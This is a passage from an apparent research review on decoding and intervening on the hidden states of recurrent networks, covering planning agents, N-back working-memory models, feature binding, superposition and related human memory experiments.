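| Layer of the agent | Agent's route, decoder's vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, decoder's vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, presumably because any large disturbance on the short route can make the agent avoid it. Without that comparison, the 56.2 per cent success rate for boxes in the first layer would look like much stronger evidence than it is. In the plotted examples, the rest of the decoded plan changed to fit the new route, which suggests that the agent had replanned.

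Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analysed another agent with the same kind of architecture. Its hidden state is made up of channels, which are grids with one number for each square of the board. They found that many single channels represent movement in one direction, so they could change the plan without a decoder. They counted how often an intervention made the agent take a chosen alternative action. For box movements, changing the channels succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time and adding decoder vectors succeeded 82.5 per cent of the time. For the agent's own movements, the rates were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. A weak effect from adding a decoder's vector can therefore mean that the vector is a poor way to change a property, even though the network uses that property.

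Even 53.2 per cent understates the role of the agent-movement channels, because the test included moves that push a box and, according to Taufeeque and colleagues, these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing one. Averaging over situations can hide that a property is decisive in some and unused in others, as location might be in a network that performs several N-back tasks.

They also erased only what a channel had stored, by setting its previous value to zero and letting the network recompute it from the current view of the board. Doing this to the 59 channels that carry the plan lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels and 41.3 per cent for a random 37 of the plan channels. An N-back researcher could use the same method to separate an object's stored location from the location of the object now on the screen.

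In both studies, the decoded plan is relevant to the task. The studies show that the methods can detect when a recurrent network uses decoded information, but they do not show whether networks use task-irrelevant properties.

### When an intervention misleads

Barez and colleagues warn that erasing a property can leave traces of it or remove part of a different concept, and either would make the effect on behaviour hard to interpret. In an N-back network, for example, erasing the identity of a chair can also erase the fact that it was a chair. Performance on category trials would then fall even if the network never used the identity.

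Erasing a location can likewise weaken the category signal if the location and category directions overlap. To guard against this, a researcher can erase only the difference between chair A and chair B, which leaves the category alone, or check after erasing a location that the network's states still separate the categories by as much as before. Erasing the same number of random directions shows how much damage to expect from any erasure of that size.

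If an intervention changes nothing, the result is also ambiguous. Barez and colleagues point out that the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same answer by another route. The intervention may also have failed to work. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) gives an example from a language model that writes out its reasoning. The researchers tried to shift the model's states towards a different answer. As a check, they applied the shift at the point where the model states its answer, where it should have worked, but it changed none of 400 answers. They therefore drew no conclusion from its failure elsewhere. Swapping whole states did change which candidate answer the model mentioned next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.3 per cent without a swap.

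The most serious objection to interventions that do change behaviour is that they may put the network in a state it would never reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues found that three common intervention methods can produce such states. Swapping part of one state into another can do so even when both original states are natural. Suppose the normal states fill a disc of radius 1, and a researcher combines the horizontal position of a state at the far right, (1, 0), with the vertical position of one at the top, (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), lies about 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc.

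An unnatural state can give the expected result for the wrong reason. Grant, Han and colleagues built a small network with two classes of input, A and B, and shifted the B states by the average difference between the classes. The network then classified them as A, as expected, but in one of the two cases the change came entirely from a hidden unit that is inactive for every natural input. When the researchers moved the shifted states back into the normal range of class A, that unit became inactive and the effect disappeared. They also showed that a shift can seem harmless in one context and change the answer in another, so testing a single task or time step isn't enough.

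*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts that Makelov and colleagues constructed a concrete case of an intervention that works for the wrong reason, and that Wu and colleagues argued about how often such cases arise in practice. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows in advance which interventions on a real network work for the right reason.

Defenders of interventions can reply that leaving the normal range isn't always harmful, because if the unusual part of the state lies in the behavioural null-space, it can't explain a change in the output. Researchers can also keep interventions closer to natural states. Grant, Han and colleagues penalised distance from the average natural state with the intended properties. On artificial data, this reduced their measure of the mismatch from 0.032 to 0.007, while the swaps still succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time. They acknowledge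 that a smaller mismatch makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

Researchers can often intervene on an N-back network without putting it in a state it would not normally reach. They can choose a donor trial that has the same objects, task and step and differs only in the first object's location, then replace the network's entire state with the donor's. This is a stronger test of whether the network uses the stored location than the perturbation that Lei and colleagues applied, which made the networks answer "no action" where a changed memory should have led to "non-match".

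### What to expect from an N-back network

Suppose a GRU trained on all nine tasks is performing a 2-back category trial, and a decoder can still recover the first object's location after the object has disappeared. The researcher replaces the network's hidden state with the one from a matched trial in which the first object appeared in a different location, then presents the third object and lets the network respond.

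The first step is to confirm that the method works on location trials, where the same swap should make the network answer as if the first object had been in the donor's location. If it doesn't, we can't conclude anything from a lack of effect on category trials. Researchers should record the probability of each response as well as the response itself, because a small disturbance may shift the probabilities without changing which response is most likely.

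| Test | If the location is idle | If it interferes |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the location on category trials | response probabilities stay the same | response probabilities change, with no benefit to accuracy |
| Erase the location on category trials | no change | accuracy stays the same or improves |
| Compare non-matches in category where the location does and doesn't match | equally many false "match" responses | probably more false "match" responses when the location matches |

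The test in the last row needs no intervention or decoder. If the network's answers about category depend on whether the third object appears in the same place as the first, the state must have carried the first location forward. Behaviour can therefore provide evidence of retention as well as influence. But a network may still carry the location even if its answers show no such dependence.

A third possible result on category trials is that erasing the location lowers accuracy, while random erasures do not and the category remains as easy to decode as before. That would be evidence that the network uses the location for the category task, perhaps to keep successive objects apart.

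A property that is irrelevant to one task may still be available for another. To test this, the researcher can start a trial with the code for the 2-back category task and switch to the code for the 2-back location task just before the third object appears. If the network correctly reports whether the third object is in the same location as the first, it has used a location that it stored while location was irrelevant. Replacing the stored first location with one from a donor trial before the task switch should then change the answer to match the donor's location.

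Failure on this test would be harder to interpret. Lei and colleagues never changed the task in the middle of a trial, and their GRUs encoded the same property differently in different tasks. The network might therefore store the location in a format it can't use for the location task. Training the network on such changes would remove this difficulty but change what the test measures, because training would then favour storing the location on every category trial.

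A network trained only on category has no location task to switch to, so researchers cannot check the swap method on location trials. They can check it on category instead, since swapping the first object's stored category from chair to car should change the answer. If it does, and matched swaps of location never change the response probabilities, the network probably does not use the decodable location.

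## Separately decodable features and bound objects

A network could retain a chair's location, and even use it, without fully representing the chair. A full representation requires that all of the chair's properties be decodable and that the network's state bind them together as one object.

### What the labels leave out

Lei and colleagues decoded location, category and identity. Identity determines category, so four locations and eight identities, all equally frequent, give 32 combinations, or log₂ 32 = 5 bits. Perfect decoding would therefore show that the state carries five bits of information about an object. It could not show more, even if the state contained more, because a decoder is trained to make only the distinctions that the researcher has labelled. If viewing angle were divided into eight equally frequent ranges and decoded too, the maximum would rise to eight bits.

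Coarse labels can also hide what a network has discarded. A network that has to sort a cue into one of two classes could store the cue's exact value or only its class, and a decoder for the class would succeed either way. *The Cue or not the Cue?* therefore uses linear probes to test whether the values that recurrent networks store collapse into two. Similarly, a decoder with four location labels can't show whether an N-back network stores the chair's exact position within the top left corner.

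Decoding the viewing angle would be a demanding test of how complete a stored object representation is. The researcher should decode the angle separately for each object identity, because a chair and a car seen from the front have little in common.

In the extra experiment with textured backgrounds, the texture was behind the object, not on it. Decoding the texture would therefore suggest that the network stores the whole image rather than the object specifically. A texture on the object's surface would better test whether the network stores texture as part of the object.

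Testing the network with unfamiliar objects would show whether it stores what an object looks like or only which of eight familiar objects it is. The researcher could present two new chairs, C and D, and fit a decoder to the hidden state to distinguish them. If the network has learned only to sort pictures into eight types, it may treat both as chair A, in which case the decoder will fail. This is a real possibility because the networks perform poorly with new objects.

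### Two scenes with the same features

Even a complete list would leave out the pairing. Suppose one scene has a red object on the left and a blue one on the right, and a second scene has blue on the left and red on the right. If a network has one vector for each feature and adds up the vectors of everything present, the states are

scene 1: (red + left) + (blue + right)
scene 2: (blue + left) + (red + right)

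The two sums are equal, so a decoder can detect that red, blue, left and right are all present, but no decoder, linear or otherwise, can recover which colour was on which side.

A network can preserve the pairing between features in two common ways. It can use a conjunction code, which has a separate vector for each combination, such as "red on the left". Alternatively, it can put each item in its own subspace, so that features in the same subspace belong to the same item.

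| Code | What the four numbers stand for | Red left, blue right | Blue left, red right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of features | red, blue, left, right | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| Conjunctions | red-left, red-right, blue-left, blue-right | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| One subspace per item | colour and side of item 1, colour and side of item 2 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (−1, 1, 1, −1) |

In the last row, +1 means red or left, −1 means blue or right, and the object on the left comes first.

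If each conjunction of features has its own vector, the number of vectors multiplies with each added property. Eight identities and four locations need 32 vectors, and adding eight viewing angles would raise this to 256. With one vector per feature, the same three properties need only 20 vectors for each item's subspace.

To find out which code a network uses, a researcher needs scenes that contain the same features and differ only in the pairing, with either object coming first equally often. Two questions for a linear decoder then separate the codes:

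| Question | Sum of features | Conjunctions | One subspace per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| What colour was on the left? | 50% | 100% | 75% at best |
| What colour was the first item? | 50% | 50% | 100% |

With one subspace per item, the state contains the full pairing, although the 75 per cent can look like partial loss of it. The colour on the left is an exclusive or of the first item's colour and side, which a linear decoder can't compute. The researcher can still recover the pairing by decoding the first item's colour and side separately.

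### Partly conjunctive codes

A code can also mix separate features with their conjunction. Suppose the state has three numbers for each object: its colour c (+1 for red, −1 for green), its shape s (+1 for a bike, −1 for a couch) and g × c × s, where g sets the strength of the conjunction. If a red bike and a green couch are present, the third numbers add up to 2g. For a green bike and a red couch they add up to −2g, so their sum distinguishes the two pairings.

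A shape decoder also generalises less well across colours when g is larger. A decoder trained on red objects has weights proportional to (0, 1, g). Its score is s(1 + g²) for red objects and s(1 − g²) for green ones. With g = 0.5, the size of the score drops from 1.25 to 0.75.

*Interactive shape and color representation in visual working memory* (Xu, Swinchoski and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a drop in brain scans. Twelve people remembered both the shape and the colour of red or green bikes and couches for about 11 seconds. While people were taking in the objects, decoders trained to distinguish the shapes in one colour worked just as well on the other. During the delay, the decoders still worked on the other colour, but significantly less well than on the colour they were trained on, in areas that specialise in shape and colour. The researchers conclude that memory combines the two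 properties more than perception does.

The experiment does not show that the combination keeps objects separate. The two pictures in each trial always showed the same kind of object in the same colour category, so people never had to remember which shape went with which colour.

In an artificial network without noise, accuracy might not drop, because the decoder in the example classifies both colours perfectly for any g below 1. The researcher should therefore compare the sizes of the scores or add noise.

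### Binding by age

N-back trials make binding much easier than the two scenes do, because only one object is on the screen at a time. Leave out the squashing function and let each object contribute the sum of a category vector and a location vector. If a chair appears at location a and then a car at location b, the state after the second object is

h = W (chair + a) + (car + b)

If the two locations trade places, the state is

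h′ = W (chair + b) + (car + a)

The difference is h − h′ = (W − I)(a − b), where I is the identity matrix. So the pairing is lost only if W leaves a − b unchanged, as a perfect accumulator would. Almost any other W gives the two sequences different states, even though the network has no conjunction code, because W has transformed the older object's features one more time than the newer object's. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) analyses how accurately a recurrent network can retrieve tokens from this kind of sum.

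The chronological subspaces in the N-back networks could bind an object's properties in this way if the networks retain both its category and its task-irrelevant location. But W can be random, so an untrained network may bind them too. Evidence of binding therefore needs to be compared with an untrained baseline, just as evidence of retention does.

Lei and colleagues decoded each property separately and did not test whether the network keeps an object's properties paired. A researcher could test this on category trials by comparing sequences in which the first two objects trade locations, and decoding the first object's category and location after the third object has arrived. Both decoders have to succeed on the same trials. If the location decoder's errors tend to be the second object's location rather than one where nothing appeared, the network has probably kept the locations but matched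 them to the wrong objects.

A harder test would put two objects in the same picture, where age can't distinguish them.

### Slots in the prefrontal cortex and in networks

Recordings from monkeys prompted much of the recent work on how networks keep several items separate. In *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, monkeys saw three of six possible targets in sequence and, after a delay, had to look at them in the same order. During the delay, activity in the prefrontal cortex split into three nearly orthogonal subspaces, one for each position in the sequence.

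*A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* explains that single neurons in such recordings respond to conjunctions of a location and a position in the sequence. Neurons that each combine a location with a position can together form one subspace per position, so conjunctions and separate subspaces can be compatible. The subspaces are active at the same time but are not independent.

Artificial networks can develop similar slots without any special design. Wang, Fusi and Stachenfeld (2025), in *Brain-like Slot Representation for Sequence Working Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained standard networks to recall a sequence in order. Some networks stored each item in a fixed slot and also worked on sequences of new lengths. Others stored items in subspaces that changed over time, and made ordering errors when the length was new. These errors are failures of binding, because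 the network recalls an item but assigns it to the wrong position.

The chronological subspaces of the N-back networks look more like the second kind. All trials had six pictures, so we don't know whether longer sequences would make the networks mix up objects.

*Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables* (2021) suggests why an item's code would have to move. Its networks received two lines in sequence and had to report both orientations. Both lines arrived through the same input units, so the second would have interfered with the memory of the first if that memory had stayed in place. The networks moved the first orientation to a different subspace while encoding the second, and the two ended up in nearly orthogonal subspaces.

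In these experiments, each item had only one property to remember, such as a location or an orientation. The experiments show that networks and brains can link a property to its place in a sequence, but not that they link an object's properties to each other.

A task with two coloured items comes closer. *A recurrent neural network model of prefrontal brain activity* models recordings from monkeys that remembered a colour at each of two locations until a cue showed which one they would need. Before the cue, the colours at each location formed a ring, and the two rings lay in planes at almost 90 degrees to each other, so red at the first location and blue at the second produced a different state from the reverse. If the rings had been aligned at this stage, adding the two colours' representations would have given the same state for both arrangements, as in the two scenes. After the cue, the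 rings did align, and the chosen colour had the same format whichever location it came from.

### Too many features for too long

Storing features in separate subspaces takes dimensions, and *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands* investigates what happens when a network has too few. Its networks receive a stream of inputs and have to output each one after a delay of k steps, so they always need to hold the current input and the previous k. The direction that represents an input in the space of hidden states changes with each step after it arrives. If there are more directions than units, some of them have to overlap, which the paper calls "temporal superposition".

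Overlap can cause two kinds of error. In projection interference, the readout responds to an input of the wrong age. In composition interference, two inputs add up to a state that looks like a third input. Suppose an input has the direction (1, 1) when it arrives, (1, 0) one step later and (0, 1) after two steps. Two inputs that are one and two steps old then add up to (1, 1), the same state as a single new input, so a decoder would detect an object that was not present.

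The researchers also gave networks with two hidden units and rectified activity (no output below zero) five input features of decreasing importance. As the delay grew, the networks dropped whole features instead of keeping each for part of the time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives the number of features they kept at each delay. Multiplying it by the number of ages gives the number of directions in the state:

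| Delay | Features kept | Ages to cover | Directions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

Storing two features at a delay of 3 would have required eight directions, apparently more than two units could handle. Keeping a feature for only part of the delay would have been useless, because the network has to output it at the end.

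These networks lost a feature for inputs of every age rather than all the features of one input. This suggests a way to test whether an N-back network stores objects as units. A GRU of normal size has plenty of capacity to store either separate features or whole objects, so a researcher could shrink the hidden state or increase N until performance suffers. A network that stores separate features might then lose the location of every object, while one that stores whole objects should lose all the properties of some objects together.

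The same experiments show that recurrent networks can learn to forget. An input older than k steps is useless and can interfere. A linear network can remove it only gradually, by shrinking it at every step, but a rectified network can push its contribution below zero, where it has no effect on the next state. So recurrent networks don't necessarily retain everything. However, the theory works best when inputs are rare, so it may apply less well to an N-back network, which gets a new object at every step.

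### Easy decoding tasks and other objects

In *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*, Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024) looked for separate object representations in nine image models. Most are transformers, which divide a picture into patches and compute a vector, called a token, for each patch. The researchers chose photographs with two objects, such as a cat or dog with a chair, bench, bed or couch, and fitted linear decoders to the tokens from each object's part of the picture.

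Decoders could usually use one object's tokens to identify the other object as well. In the last layer of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, they did this with 88 per cent accuracy when there were two options and 60 per cent when there were four. In a convolutional version of CLIP, where information spreads less freely across the picture, the figures were 80 and 59 per cent.

A decoder may thus read "cat" from the tokens that cover a couch. Likewise, a location decoded from the part of an N-back network's state that stores the first object may not be that object's location. Khajuria and colleagues also mention a benchmark on which CLIP and BLIP, a model that can write captions, assigned features to the wrong objects, although both models' tokens contain much information about what is in the picture.

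High accuracy is also less impressive when the options are few and very different, since a crude cue may be enough to separate them. To guard against this, Khajuria and colleagues chose similar objects within each set and made all combinations equally frequent, so that a decoder couldn't infer the couch from the cat. They then trained decoders to choose among 20 other categories. The results correlated highly with those from the object pairs, so it is unlikely that the first task was just too easy.

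The larger set of objects that Lei and colleagues used in an extra experiment would allow a harder test of the N-back networks, in which a decoder has to tell four chairs apart.

### What people keep of a remembered object

Psychologists have long debated whether people who try to remember one feature of an object also store its other features. The view that they do is called "object-based encoding", and the full-object claim resembles it.

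Much of the evidence for this view comes from tasks in which people remember, say, an object's shape and then judge whether the shape has changed. They do worse when the irrelevant colour changes. Critics reply that people may notice the colour changing and start to treat it as relevant.

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Object-based Encoding in Visual Working Memory*, avoided this problem by never changing the irrelevant feature between the remembered object and the test. Twenty-two people memorised the colour of a shape. 190 milliseconds after it disappeared, they searched for a tilted line among upright ones, each inside a coloured shape. The search took 998 milliseconds on average when nothing matched the remembered object, 1,065 when a shape around an upright line had the remembered colour, and 1,036 when one had only the remembered outline. The outline slowed the search even though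 it was irrelevant to both tasks, so people must have stored it at least briefly.

This effect of irrelevant features may depend on the delay. Gao and colleagues note that similar experiments with delays of one to four seconds did not find it, and that irrelevant features may begin to fade after 1 to 1.5 seconds. *Verbal working memory performance and proactive interference are largely unaffected* summarises further evidence that people drop irrelevant visual features quickly. In its own tests of memory for words, 17 of 19 comparisons showed no benefit from repeating an irrelevant font colour.

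But some traces last longer. In *Behaviorally Irrelevant Feature Matching Increases Neural and Behavioral Working Memory Readout*, Karabay, Wolff and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to remember the orientation of a striped pattern. A second pattern appeared 1.5 seconds after the first disappeared, and people compared the two orientations faster when the stripes were equally fine, although fineness was irrelevant to the task. In *Auditory objects in working memory include task-irrelevant features*, Fischer, Nolting and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect with sounds. When people had to remember a sound's pitch or location, they recognised a match more accurately if the irrelevant feature also matched. The traces may be imprecise, since *The Interplay Between Multisensory Processing and Attention in Working Memory* cites evidence that people can retrieve irrelevant features only with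 low precision.

Decoding studies have mostly suggested that people can store one feature of an object without the others. In *Stimulus-Specific Delay Activity in Human Primary Visual Cortex*, Serences and colleagues used brain scans to decode what people were remembering. *Multi-Voxel Decoding and the Topography of Maintained Information During Visual Working Memory* summarises the results: orientation could be decoded from V1 activity when people had to remember orientation, and colour when they had to remember colour. Serences and colleagues concluded that V1 stored only the feature that people intended to remember.

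*A matter of availability* also found that irrelevant features were harder to decode during the delay, but warns that the brain may keep them in a weaker signal or a different code. A weak signal is easier to decode in an artificial network, whose activity a researcher can record exactly.

Location may be a special case. Kondo and Saiki (2012), in *Feature-Specific Encoding Flexibility in Visual Working Memory*, showed people objects with a colour, a shape and a location, and sometimes switched a feature between two objects during the delay. A switch keeps the same features and changes only their pairing, as in the two scenes. People could ignore switches of an irrelevant colour or shape, but not of an irrelevant location. If networks resembled people in this, location on category trials would be the irrelevant property most likely to stay bound to its object, and its survival would be weak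 evidence about the others.

The comparison with people is also limited, because everyone who takes part in these experiments has used colour, shape and location all their life. A feature that is irrelevant to them in the laboratory has been relevant before, so they are more like the networks trained on all three properties than those trained on one.
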